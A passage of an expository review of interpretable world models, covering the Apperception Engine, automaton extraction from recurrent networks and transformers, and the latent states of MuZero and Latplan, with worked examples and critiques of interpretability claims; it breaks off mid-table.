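The engine searches for a theory by trying templates of increasing complexity. Each template fixes a type signature and limits the number and length of the rules, which leaves a large but finite set of theories. The engine encodes the readings, the unity conditions and the preference for simpler theories as a problem in answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a general solver finds solutions that satisfy stated conditions. The solver finds the simplest theory that fits the template. The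 engine stores this theory and tries the next template, because a more complex template sometimes allows a simpler theory. When time runs out, the engine returns the simplest theory it has found, which may not be the simplest possible.

### The 2020 experiments

Evans and colleagues tested the engine in five domains, with four hours per task on a desktop computer. A task counted as correct only if every hidden value was right.

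| Domain | Task | Tasks | Mean input | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata | Predict a ring of 11 cells, each of which changes according to itself and its two neighbours | 256 | 154 bits | 97.3% |
| Rhythms and tunes | Predict the loudness of each drum or note | 30 | 214 bits | 73.3% |
| Letter sequences | Continue puzzles such as b, a, b, b, b, b, b, c, b | 30 | 28 bits | 76.7% |
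| Binding | Combine light and touch sensors on the same hidden cells | 20 | 266 bits | 85.0% |
| Occlusion | Locate moving objects while others hide them | 20 | 109 bits | 90.0% |

The theories can be elegant. The letter puzzle in the table repeats the pattern b, x, b, with x moving through the alphabet. In the engine's theory, a sensor circles three unseen cells. Two of them always hold b, and the letter in the third advances each time the sensor reaches it.

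In all eight failures on the rhythms and tunes, the engine found no theory within the time and memory limits. For the cellular automata, it always found a theory that met the unity conditions and fitted the readings, but seven of these theories made a wrong prediction. These seven failures matter more for scrutiny, because someone who didn't already know the automaton's rule would not find the error by reading the theory.

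For three domains, Evans and colleagues compared the engine with simple guesses and two neural networks. They also removed parts of the engine. The figures are percentages of tasks correct:

| System | Cellular automata | Rhythms and tunes | Letter sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full engine | 97.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Always guess the same value | 8.6 | 2.5 | 26.7 |
| Repeat the last step | 29.2 | 0.0 | 33.3 |
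| Feed-forward network | 15.5 | 1.3 | 17.9 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 3.3 | 0.0 | 18.7 |
| Engine without conceptual unity | 5.3 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Engine without spatial unity | 95.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Engine without cost minimisation | 96.7 | 56.6 | 73.3 |

On the cellular automata and the letter sequences, the networks did worse than repeating the last step, and on the rhythms and tunes both scored close to zero. Evans and colleagues attribute these weak results to a shortage of data, since each network had only a single sequence to learn from. They consider this the only fair comparison because the engine was also given one sequence at a time. But the engine had other help, including templates suited to each domain, the order of the alphabet and the order of the notes. The comparison is good evidence that logical rules make it possible to learn a lot from very little data, but we can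 infer little from it about networks with ample training data, and less about the large pretrained models of 2026.

The claim of human-level performance on the letter sequences is also weaker than it sounds, because the cited human results come from 25 students working on the "Blackburn dozen" problems, while the engine's score covers 30 sequences.

The logic-programming baseline was ILASP, a general system that learns logic programs from examples. It solved the two-sensor example but ran out of memory in the three larger domains on which it was tested. For one cellular automaton with 11 cells, ILASP produced a 6,464-megabyte program for the solver, while the engine produced an 83-megabyte one. This is mainly because ILASP writes out every possible rule as a separate clause, whereas the engine treats rules as data and has the solver fill in a limited number of them. ILASP was built for a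 much wider range of problems, so the difference reflects the benefit of specialising more than a defect in ILASP.

The ablations support the unity conditions less than Evans and colleagues suggest. They report in their introduction that performance drops noticeably when any of the four is removed, but they publish results for only two. Conceptual unity is clearly essential. Without spatial unity, the system solves about four fewer of the 256 automata and one fewer of the 30 letter sequences. It does equally well on the music, where the known order of the notes already connects the sensors. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that some domains may not need spatial unity. Cost minimisation adds little accuracy outside music, but they also favour it because people find shorter theories easier to read.

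### Is the model "fully interpretable"?

Evans and colleagues call the model "fully interpretable" because a person can interpret its present state and understand why it moves to the next. Much of this is right, because the engine makes its predictions by running the theory itself. The theory is therefore faithful by construction, unlike a simplified description of some other mechanism. For any change in a sensor, a reader can find the rule responsible and the facts that triggered it.

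The meaning of the symbols is harder to work out. People chose the words "on" and "off", but p1, p2 and p3 are arbitrary labels, like K1 to K5 in the relabelled lock. Working out what they mean is easy for a cycle of three states, but the theory for a mazurka rhythm has 16 rules with 44 conditions between them, and the one for "Three Blind Mice" has 10 rules and 34 initial facts. These are the kind of large programs that Evans and colleagues concede are less readable, even though they come from inputs of under 300 bits.

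Even a tiny theory can trip up an expert. One of the automata, known as Rule 110, has an eight-row table of updates, which the engine compressed into two rules:

```
r(X,Y) ∧ on(X) ∧ off(Y) ⇒ on(Y)
r(X,Y) ∧ r(Y,Z) ∧ on(X) ∧ on(Y) ∧ on(Z) ⇒ off(Y)
```

The engine's input did not include which cells were neighbours, so it had to construct the relation r from the readings. In Rule 110, an "off" cell turns on when the cell to its right is on, so r(X,Y) must mean that Y is immediately to the left of X. Evans and colleagues mistakenly describe it as Y being to the right of X. This may be only a writing error, but invented relations make such mistakes easy, even for researchers explaining a two-rule theory from their own system.

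The evaluation also measured the engine's predictions but not what readers could do with its theories, so "fully interpretable" is a claim about the form of the model. The claim is fair for small theories if "interpretable" means that a patient reader can work out what the symbols stand for, though perhaps not at a glance.

The reader also can't see how the input was turned into symbols, because the 2020 engine receives it already in that form. Some earlier process has decided that a sensor is "on" or that a note has loudness 2. If that process is wrong, the theory may be clear but based on mistaken readings. Evans and colleagues list the need for pre-divided input as a limitation. They also note that the rules are fully deterministic and that the search is too large for anything beyond small and medium-sized problems. To scale up, they suggest using techniques from Popper, a newer rule-learning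 program, and building complex theories gradually out of simpler ones.

### Learning from pixels

In *Making sense of raw input*, Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues (2021) removed the need for ready-made symbols by putting a neural network in front of the engine. The network sorts pieces of raw input, such as parts of an image, into classes. When the classification is ambiguous, the network passes on an "or" statement, for example that a digit is 1 or 6, and the engine selects the option that fits the best theory.

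In a test with handwritten digits, the network had already learned the ten digits. At one point in the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, it gave an image a higher probability of being a 6 than a 1. The engine still read the image as a 1 because its theory placed the sensor on a cell that always holds 1. A person can follow this reasoning from the rules, but the rules don't explain why the network favoured the 6.

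In the other two experiments, the solver found the network's weights and the theory's rules together. This creates a new way to cheat. Suppose a sequence alternates between two letters, and that the first has the codes 00 and 01 and the second has 10 and 11. A network that puts all four codes in one class makes the theory trivial, because nothing ever seems to change. To prevent this, the scoring formula subtracts the theory's cost and then, for each reading, the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct inputs in its class. With six readings, the two scores are:

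- Two classes, and two rules to alternate between them: −5 − (6 × 1) = −11
- One class and no rules: −1 − (6 × 2) = −13

So the theory that distinguishes the letters wins, and its lead grows with the length of the sequence.

The opaque part of this version is the network that turns pixels into symbols. The states and transition rules are still written in logic. Evans and colleagues also encode the network's weights, which are all 0 or 1, as facts in the same logic program as the rules. A reader can look up any weight, but nobody has said what the weights mean, and encoding them in logic doesn't explain them.

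The hardest test was Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a man pushes blocks around a grid. The engine received noisy images of a four-by-four board, along with the player's moves, and had up to 48 hours for each sequence. People specified where the grid lines were and the number of object types. The engine's best theory has twelve rules. Four describe how the man moves, four define when a block is pushed in each direction, and four describe how a pushed block moves. The engine invented the four "pushed" predicates, which this time correspond to something a person would naturally name.

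A recurrent network, trained for comparison, had a bottleneck that forced it to represent the next board in nearly discrete symbols. People could read its states but not its rules. The decoded boards roughly matched the real ones, though the network seemed to focus on large objects such as the blocks and sometimes to miss the man. It never reached perfect accuracy, even with many more examples.

For three of ten Sokoban sequences, the engine found a theory that predicted every remaining step correctly. Evans and colleagues then read all three theories and could confirm only one as correct for every possible map. All three had perfect test scores, so inspection revealed a difference that testing had missed. Evans and colleagues note that even the confirmed theory doesn't cover when a move is allowed, such as the rule against pushing a block into another block. They already knew the rules of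 Sokoban and could check each theory against them, an advantage most inspectors would lack.

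## Finite automata extracted from recurrent networks

The Apperception Engine expresses its theory in logic from the start. Some researchers instead train a network in the usual way and then look for a small automaton that behaves like it. Recurrent networks suit this approach because they already move from state to state, as the door lock does. A network has far too many possible state vectors to draw, but an automaton with a few states fits on a sheet of paper, with circles for the states and labelled arrows for the transitions.

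The networks in this research usually accept or reject strings. After the last symbol of a string, a classifier makes this decision from the network's state vector. An automaton accepts a string if its state after the last symbol is an accepting state, and otherwise rejects it. The set of strings that a network or automaton accepts is its language.

### Grouping the state vectors

Suppose a network with two neurons has learned to recognize strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s. Its state vector is always near (0.9, −0.8) after an even number of 1s and near (−0.7, 0.6) after an odd number. The exact values vary from string to string, but they form two clouds. If we treat each cloud as one state and run the network one more step from each to find the transitions, we get a two-state automaton.

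*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, by Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav, outlines two early methods. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided each neuron's range into equal intervals and treated every resulting box as a state. They tried this on networks with 8 neurons, but with 50 neurons, even two intervals per neuron give over a quadrillion boxes. Other researchers used k-means, which sorts vectors into k groups of near neighbours, with k chosen in advance. Both methods fix the groups before exploring how the network moves between them, so neither can correct a group that contains vectors the network processes differently.

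### L* and the even number of 1s

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav instead adapted L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an unknown automaton from a teacher that answers two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the unknown automaton accepts a given string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it isn't, the teacher supplies a counterexample, a string that the proposed automaton misclassifies.

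L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row belongs to a string, each column to an ending, and each cell holds the answer for the string followed by that ending. Two strings with different rows must lead to different states, because at least one ending produces different answers for them. L* treats strings with matching rows as leading to the same state until a new column distinguishes them.

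For the even number of 1s, the table starts with the empty string, written ε, as the only known state and the only ending. L* also asks about each string that is one symbol longer:

| String | Role | In the language? |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Known state | Yes |
| 0 | ε, then 0 | Yes |
| 1 | ε, then 1 | No |

The row for 0 matches the row for ε, so a 0 leads back to the same state. The row for 1 matches no known state. This means the table is not closed, because it contains a transition to a state it doesn't have yet. L* makes 1 a known state and asks about 10 and 11:

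| String | Role | In the language? | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | Known state | Yes | |
| 1 | Known state | No | |
| 0 | ε, then 0 | Yes | ε |
| 10 | 1, then 0 | No | 1 |
| 11 | 1, then 1 | Yes | ε |

The table is now closed. It must also be consistent, which means that if two known states have matching rows, their rows still match after one more symbol. Here the two known states have different rows, so there is nothing to check. L* reads the automaton off the table:

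| State | After 0 | After 1 | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ε | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | ε | No |

The teacher confirms that this is correct, and L* stops after five membership queries and one equivalence query.

The door lock shows why L* needs counterexamples. Suppose the teacher reports only whether the siren is sounding. The siren is silent at the start and after any single right code, wrong code or reset, so all four rows match, and L* proposes a one-state automaton in which the siren never sounds. The teacher must then give a counterexample, such as three wrong codes, which set off the siren. L* then adds "two wrong codes" as an ending. This ending sets off the siren after one wrong code but not from the start, so L* treats these as different states. If the teacher never misses a counterexample, L* always finds the smallest correct automaton.

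### A network as the teacher

A network can answer membership queries by classifying the string. Equivalence queries are harder, because checking a network against an automaton on every possible string is probably intractable. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second automaton, whose states are groups of the network's state vectors. All the vectors start in one group. The software explores both automata in parallel, shortest strings first, and matches each group with a state of the automaton that L* proposed.

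In the example, the single group first matches the state ε. After a 1, the network's vector is still in that group, but the proposed automaton has moved to its other state. One group now matches two states, so either the proposal or the grouping is wrong. The software looks for an ending that separates the two states (here ε is enough) and runs both strings through the network. The network accepts the empty string and rejects 1, as the proposal predicts, so the grouping is wrong. The software splits the group and starts again. If the network's output had differed from the prediction for either string, the software would have passed that string to L* as a counterexample.

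The network itself classifies every counterexample, so all of them are genuine, and every state in the extracted automaton reflects a distinction the network makes. But the software can finish its search and still miss a difference between the automaton and the network.

### Errors in networks with perfect test scores

Weiss and colleagues first tested the method on the seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark of simple languages, one of which consists of all strings without three 0s in a row. They extracted the correct automaton for each language in under two seconds. They then trained nine networks on random ten-state automata with a three-letter alphabet. Eight of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and the other had 155. On average, the extracted automata agreed with their networks on more than 99% of random strings, even strings of 1,000 symbols. Omlin and Giles's method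 failed to produce a complete automaton for any of these networks within 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

The more interesting results come from three networks that scored 100% on both their training strings and 2,000 test strings. Weiss and colleagues ran the extraction on each for 400 seconds:

| Language | Training strings | Strings the network wrongly accepts | Largest automaton reported |
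|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 40,000 | 25.net, 5x.nem, 2hs.net | 134 states |
| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | 20,000 | aca11, blw11 | 118 states |
| Lists in square brackets | 20,000 | `[S,,` and `[0,F` | 441 states |

None of the accepted "email addresses" contains an @. For the email network, random sampling found no counterexample in the same 400 seconds other than one the researchers had supplied. So searching with the network's internal states found errors that testing had missed.

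However, software did most of the scrutiny. No person examined the state vectors, and few people would want to read an automaton with 441 states. The 134-state automaton for email addresses wasn't worth reading, since it agreed with the network on the training strings little better than chance. Instead, a short list of strings helped the researchers, because anyone can see that 25.net is not an email address.

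People can read smaller automata, but these may not match the network. At one point L* produced a small candidate automaton for the bracketed lists, and its diagram shows that it accepts lists with a comma just before the closing bracket. A reader could spot this mistake, but would have to run such a list through the network to find out whether the network accepts it too. The software soon found another string on which this automaton and the network disagreed.

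Balanced parentheses are a harder case, because no finite automaton can count open brackets without limit. L* produced a series of automata that handled increasingly deep nesting, up to eight levels. One of the last counterexamples for one network was an unbalanced string that the network accepted. A reader who had stopped at the automaton for five levels would have wrongly concluded that the network rejects six levels of nesting.

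### Giving the states a meaning

L* identifies a state only by a string that leads to it. With two states, it's easy to see that ε means "even so far" and 1 means "odd so far". In general, though, an extracted automaton has readable rules but no descriptive names for its states, like the lock's table with labels K1 to K5.

*Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (Hammerschmidt, Lin and colleagues, 2016) lists four properties that make automata readable. People can draw them as graphs. Every step of the computation works the same way, so a person can check it by hand. An automaton can generate example strings, and people can use software to check, for example, whether a condition will eventually hold. Finally, many people already know automata from designing systems. But the paper argues that an automaton's interpretation depends on what its user needs and intends, and isn't inherent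 in the automaton.

Their examples show how much understanding an automaton depends on the reader's knowledge. In one, researchers learned an automaton from a printer's control software. People who knew the design could recognise some states with few connections at the edge of the diagram as deadlocks, and looking at the diagram helped to find bugs the developers hadn't known about. In another, biologists could compare a learned automaton with the known cell cycle of yeast.

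Hammerschmidt and colleagues also learned an automaton from the behaviour of drivers following another car. It contains a loop through states 1, 6, 11 and 16. The labels on the arrows describe a driver who is close behind the other car and slower, then at the same speed, then faster, then at the same speed again. The researchers interpret the loop as following at a short distance while keeping the difference in speed near zero. This interpretation comes from the labels, which people had defined beforehand, and not from the state numbers. None of these automata came from a neural network, and the researchers didn't test whether other readers would interpret them the same way.

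An automaton can be easier to read when it leaves out some of a system's behavior. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) describes an online store that crashes when a customer adds an item twice and then removes it. An automaton that accepts exactly the inputs that cause the crash has 20 states, because it must also track actions such as logging in and out. If the teacher doesn't have to classify every input, the algorithm finds a smaller automaton that still describes the bug. The paper notes that the teacher can miss a counterexample, and the algorithm then accepts an automaton that is too small.

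### Agreement beyond the strings checked

Weiss and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee that the automaton and the network are equivalent. In one of 54 runs on random languages, it stopped at a poorly matching two-state automaton for a network that had learned from a five-state one. Newer methods have the same problem. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) extract automata from networks whose inputs are numbers, labelling the arrows with ranges such as "0 to 10". They record runs of a network and merge states with similar vectors. Their automata have at most four states and agreed fully with the networks on 14 test languages. They still warn that such an automaton may accept strings the network rejects, and that with too few recorded runs it may also reject strings the network accepts.

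In transformers, the networks behind current language models, attention lets each position draw directly on all earlier tokens, so no single state vector is carried from one step to the next. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer, then extracted an automaton from the imitation. They acknowledge that its transitions are more a "simulation" than a true depiction of how the transformer works. On eight of 16 languages, the automaton and the transformer agreed on every test string. On four languages that the transformer had failed to learn, they agreed on only 69% to 76%. Zhang and colleagues take the large size of some automata, around 30 states, as evidence that the transformer had memorised strings. It may have, but an automaton that disagrees with a transformer on a quarter of strings is weak evidence about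 how the transformer works.

In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) showed that the imitation is unnecessary. They treat the activations just before the output layer as the state, which the transformer recomputes from the whole string each time. One of their test languages was parity, the strings with an odd number of 1s, so its automaton is the one worked out above with the accepting state switched. They trained three small transformers on parity with strings of 32 symbols. In two of the three runs, the extraction returned the correct two-state automaton in under a quarter of a second.

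However, the transformers had not learned parity. On strings of 100 symbols, they made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and over the last ten positions they were right less than half the time. The extraction had searched short strings first and stopped before it reached any that exposed the problem. Someone who read only the automaton would think the transformers could compute parity for strings of any length.

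The same method also gave the best example in this literature of a readable automaton exposing a fault. For the language of strings made up only of 1s, a correct automaton needs a dead-end state for strings that contain a 0. Adriaensen and Maene trained three transformers only on accepted strings, so they never saw a 0. The extracted automata matched the transformers on every prediction checked, and all lacked the dead-end state. A common test measure can hide this fault, because it counts a string as rejected once the network marks any symbol as invalid and ignores everything after that. The missing state is obvious when the diagram of an extracted automaton is compared with that of the correct one, since both are very small.

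Even an accurate automaton may describe the data more than what the network has learned. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states and known transition probabilities. He sorted the activations into four groups with k-means and estimated the probabilities of moving between them. The figures below measure the distance from the true probabilities, so lower is better:

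| How clearly the symbols reveal the hidden state | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Partly | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

When the state was clear from the symbols, an untrained network gave almost the same transitions as a trained one. This is possible because even random weights pass on information about recent symbols. Training made a clear difference only in the middle case. In the last case, the trained networks predicted the next symbol almost as well as is mathematically possible, but the transitions the method recovered were no better than those obtained from shuffled states.

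X tested this more directly by replacing an activation with one from another string. In the first two cases, the output changed much less when both activations were in the same group than when they were in different groups, so the groups had something to do with how these networks made their predictions.

### Automata for larger models

In principle, every transformer that computes with fixed-precision numbers has an exact automaton. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) proves this for one family of transformers, leaving out the final step that turns scores into probabilities. The automaton matches the transformer bit for bit, but its states are strings of bits that encode the activations. Even a tiny model with 16 activations of 16 bits each would need at least 2^256 states, or about 10^77.

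Automata can also be too large to read even when the language is simple. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) points out that the number of states grows exponentially with depth for the nested grammars it studies. For example, an automaton that checks matching brackets only has to count the open ones if there is one kind of bracket, but with two kinds it has to track their order, which takes 2,047 states for nesting up to ten levels deep.

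*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds compact automata from the recorded steps of language-model agents and uses them to predict an agent's next step or to stop a run that is likely to fail. Such an automaton may be more useful in practice than a bit-for-bit one, but it describes what the agents did rather than the states of the underlying model.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose a way to extract automata that give each string a number, such as a probability, instead of a yes or no. They first rewrite the attention calculation of a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network. Their formula divides by the total weight once too often, but this is easy to correct. They then fill in a table of strings and endings, as L* does, but with numbers as entries. The number of independent rows is the number of states the automaton needs.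 The table covers only strings up to a chosen length, and it grows very fast. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of two tokens, it would have 2.5 billion rows.

Agarwal and colleagues also offer a statistical test of whether a model's outputs follow nearly the same probabilities as an automaton's. They suggest that people could then reason about the model through the automaton. But two models can pass this test and still differ completely on rare strings, which may be the ones a safety inspector most wants to know about. The states are also no easier to name, because the transitions are matrices of real numbers that anyone could scramble, like the lock's, without changing the value of any string.

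## MuZero and Latplan, which plan over states without human meaning

A neural network can learn a world model, which predicts how an environment will change, often in response to an agent's actions. The agent can then plan by comparing the predicted results of several actions before it takes one. MuZero and Latplan both plan over states that come from a neural network and that nobody gave a meaning. MuZero's transition rules are also a neural network, whereas Latplan writes its rules out as statements that anyone can read.

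### MuZero's three functions

MuZero is a program from DeepMind that matched the superhuman play of its predecessor, AlphaZero, at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and set new records on a suite of 57 Atari video games. AlphaZero had the rules of each game and used them to update the board, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. As Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, MuZero learns a model from play instead. The model consists of three functions, each a neural network:

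- The representation function, h, turns the observations so far, such as recent board positions, into a latent state: s₀ = h(observations).
- The dynamics function, g, takes a latent state and a possible action, and computes a reward and the next latent state: (r₁, s₁) = g(s₀, a₁).
- The prediction function, f, takes a latent state and computes a policy, which gives each action a probability, and a value, which estimates the reward still to come: (p, v) = f(s).

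So g is the transition function, with a reward added. To train the model, the software takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes its first position with h, and applies g five times with the actions that MuZero actually took. At each step it compares the model's predictions with three targets:

| Prediction | Target |
|---|---|
| Policy | How often MuZero's search tried each action at that point in the game |
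| Value | The final result in a board game; in Atari, the rewards of the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of what follows |
| Reward | The reward MuZero received (left out for board games) |

Training adjusts all three networks together to reduce the total error. None of the targets is a board or a screen, and Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it". Suppose someone rewrote a trained MuZero to store Ms in place of every latent state s, as in the scrambled lock, and adjusted g and f to match. Its predictions would be identical, so both versions would fit the three targets equally well.

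The latent state can also leave things out. The score at the top of an Atari screen rarely affects what happens next, so a state without it can predict future rewards just as well. But the state can hold a lot of information. For Go, it is a grid the size of the board with 256 numbers at each point, or 92,416 numbers in all.

EfficientZero, a later version of MuZero, adds a fourth target. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, it penalises the squared difference between the latent state that the dynamics function predicts and the one computed from the next real observation. This pushes the two states to agree but doesn't make them readable, because the same scrambling could apply to both.

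### One planning step

MuZero chooses each move by building a search tree. The root is the latent state of the current position, each branch is an action, and every other node is a latent state that g has computed. The tree grows through repeated simulations, 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari. A simulation follows branches down from the root until it reaches an action that the search hasn't tried from that node, and adds one new node there. At each node on the way, it takes the action with the highest score:

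score = Q + 1.25 × P × √(tries of all actions here) / (1 + N)

N is the number of times the search has tried this action from this node, Q is the average value it found when it did, and P is the action's probability in the policy from f. (The 1.25 rises very slowly as the number of tries grows.) Q gives more weight to actions that have led to high values, and the rest of the formula gives more weight to likely actions that the search has rarely tried.

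Take a puzzle for one player with two possible moves, a and b, where values run from 0 for failure to 1 for success. We can leave out a step in which MuZero rescales the values. After four simulations, all through a, the figures might be:

| Move | P | N | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 2/5 = 0.9 |
| b | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 1.25 × 0.4 × 2/1 = 1.0 |

The fifth simulation therefore tries b. The dynamics function computes a new latent state from the root and b, and the prediction function gives that state a value of, say, 0.8. Now b has N = 1 and Q = 0.8, which raises its score to about 1.36, against 0.94 for a. The sixth simulation follows b again and goes one move further, to d. If the value after d is 0.4, Q for b falls to the average of 0.8 and 0.4, which is 0.6. After the last simulation, MuZero picks a move at random, with higher odds for moves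 that the search tried more often from the root.

Much of this is easy to inspect. A log of the tree would show that b looked good at first and that d made it look worse. The search also keeps a table of the transitions it has computed, so a program can look up the state that follows b in one step. But the entry is a long list of numbers computed by a network, and a person can't tell from it what is wrong with d.

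For a board game, the reader can play out a branch's moves on a real board to see which position a node should represent. The latent state may not actually represent that position. This method also works only if the moves are legal, but MuZero excludes illegal moves only at the root, and its search can continue past the end of the game.

### What the latent states contain

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a fourth network to MuZero, a decoder that turns latent states back into boards or screens. They trained one model for each of five games: Go on a 9×9 board, Gomoku (five in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They trained the decoder together with the rest of the model, so its error also shaped the latent states. The results therefore apply to a modified MuZero, and the original's states may be harder to decode. Compared with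 versions without a decoder, the modified models were slightly stronger at both board games, better at Ms. Pacman and a little worse at Breakout and Pong.

For positions like those late in training, the decoder drew the stones in Go accurately and got the outlines of most objects in the Atari games right. It did worse on positions from early in training, which the final model rarely encountered. For these, it added blurry stones to the Go boards and left out bricks, ghosts and balls in the Atari games. The decoder is therefore least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where an inspector would probably most want a clear picture.

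Guei and colleagues then applied the dynamics function up to 20 times before decoding. In the board games, the pictures remained good for a few steps but were blurry by step 20. In the Atari games, the errors were larger and mostly affected small or moving objects. They point out that training covers only five steps, and in Atari the decoded screens were badly wrong beyond that.

The Breakout decoder often failed to draw the ball, even when it worked from a real screen with no predicted steps. The latent state probably did contain information about where the ball was, since the program averaged 359 points, more than ten times the human score that Schrittwieser and colleagues list. The decoder may have left the ball out because omitting a few pixels adds little to its error. A reader can't tell from a decoded picture alone whether a mistake in it comes from the state or the decoder.

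He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested MuZero's predictions without decoding anything. They trained MuZero on Breakout and two simpler tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). They then compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with what the same actions earned in the real environment. The error was close to zero for short sequences and grew steadily with length, even for actions that MuZero itself would choose. It was larger for sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose.

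MuZero's model is least accurate in the branches that it would rarely follow. This makes it hard to explain why MuZero did not make some other move, because the explanation depends on those branches.

He and colleagues also tested how well MuZero could plan without guidance from its learned policy. To isolate the model's contribution, they replaced the value estimates at the ends of branches with random play inside the model. Unguided planning worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in the other two tasks. They conclude that the policy both saves time and steers the search towards actions that the model predicts well. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found better results in Go, where MuZero's search performed about as well as one that used the true rules, even with a hundred times the search time it had in training. So the quality of the model seems to depend a good deal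 on the task.

### Reading a tree with impossible boards

Guei and colleagues also decoded the nodes of a search tree from Gomoku. Some nodes represented impossible positions, including one that followed a stone placed on an occupied point and another in which White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The decoded boards for these nodes were blurry, which could help a reader spot them. Such nodes become more common near the end of a game and in larger trees, as the search runs out of valid moves.

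These nodes did little harm. The value still showed a win for Black after White's late five in a row, and values in general remained accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. Training encourages this because it treats the end of a game as a state that never changes.

Guei and colleagues offer an explanation for why MuZero plays so well with an inaccurate model. The search averages values over many nodes, and in Go some estimates were too high and others too low, so the average was more accurate than a typical single estimate. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed within limits. They support this explanation with a mathematical argument, which assumes that averaged errors tend to shrink as the search adds steps. The assumption comes from their own measurements in the board games, so the argument adds little to those measurements. The benefit also has limits,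 since scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search ran to thousands of simulations.

If this explanation is right, no single branch contains the reason for a move, because the move depends on an average over hundreds of nodes whose errors partly cancel out. A person could decode one promising line into a plausible sequence of boards and still learn little about why MuZero chose the move.

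### Latplan's rules over unnamed bits

*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) introduced Latplan, a system that solves visual puzzles. Latplan learns what moves are possible from unlabeled pairs of images that show a puzzle before and after a move. Given an image of a starting position and an image of the goal, it then searches for a sequence of moves from one to the other. It is built around an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The encoder turns each image into a list of bits, the decoder turns the bits back into an image, and training makes the reconstruction as similar as possible to the original.

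Once the states are bits, Latplan can write its rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard language in which people describe planning problems. A general-purpose planner can then search for a solution. Here is a rule in this style, with invented names:

```
(:action a7
  :precondition (and (b4) (not (b17)) (b23))
  :effect       (and (not (b4)) (b17)))
```

The precondition for the action is that bits 4 and 23 are 1 and bit 17 is 0. The effect changes bit 4 to 0 and bit 17 to 1. All other bits stay the same, much as facts persist under the frame axiom in the Apperception Engine.

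| | b4 | b9 | b17 | b23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After a7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Anyone can apply this rule by hand and be certain of the result, but nobody knows what bit 17 stands for. It could mean that tile 3 is in the top row, or that the tiles in the left column add up to an odd number, or something with no ordinary description. Asai and Fukunaga illustrate PDDL with a rule that a person might write for a sliding puzzle: if a square is empty and there is a tile below it, the tile can move up, and its old square becomes empty. Both rules have the same grammar, but a reader can learn about the puzzle only from the second.

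Asai and Fukunaga write that the meaning of each state in Latplan "is not necessarily clear to a human observer". Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021), in a longer paper also titled *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, call it "an issue" that people can't interpret the sequence of states in a plan. The network determines what each bit means, and that meaning need not match any human concept. Latplan therefore decodes each state in a finished plan into an image, so that a person or robot can follow the steps. *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning* (2023) describes the same arrangement. Decoding the states makes the plan readable, but it doesn't make the rules that produced the plan readable.

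A bit may not have a stable meaning. Asai and colleagues found that in a standard version of the autoencoder, some bits flipped at random when the network received the same image twice, or two nearly identical ones. They reduced the flipping by training the network to leave a bit at 0 unless setting it to 1 helped represent the image.

### The puzzle experiments

The 2017 experiments covered eight-tile sliding puzzles made from handwritten digits or from photographs of a mandrill and a spider. They also covered the Towers of Hanoi, which involves moving disks between pegs, and LightsOut, in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. One LightsOut test distorted the whole image with a swirl.

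One version of Latplan turned each observed transition into a separate PDDL rule. The rule's precondition was the complete list of bits before the move, and its effect was the list of bits that changed. This version found the shortest solution to the hardest eight-tile puzzles, which takes 31 moves, and a 15-move solution to the four-disk Towers of Hanoi. But it needed images of every possible transition in the puzzle. Asai and Fukunaga call this version impractical and present it as a demonstration that a planner can work with learned bits.

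Another version learned from a sample of transitions, but kept its rules inside neural networks and produced no PDDL. Asai and Fukunaga gave it 100 puzzles of each kind, which they had scrambled with 7 or 14 random moves, and allowed three minutes for each:

| Puzzle | Solved after 7 moves | Solved after 14 moves |
|---|---|---|
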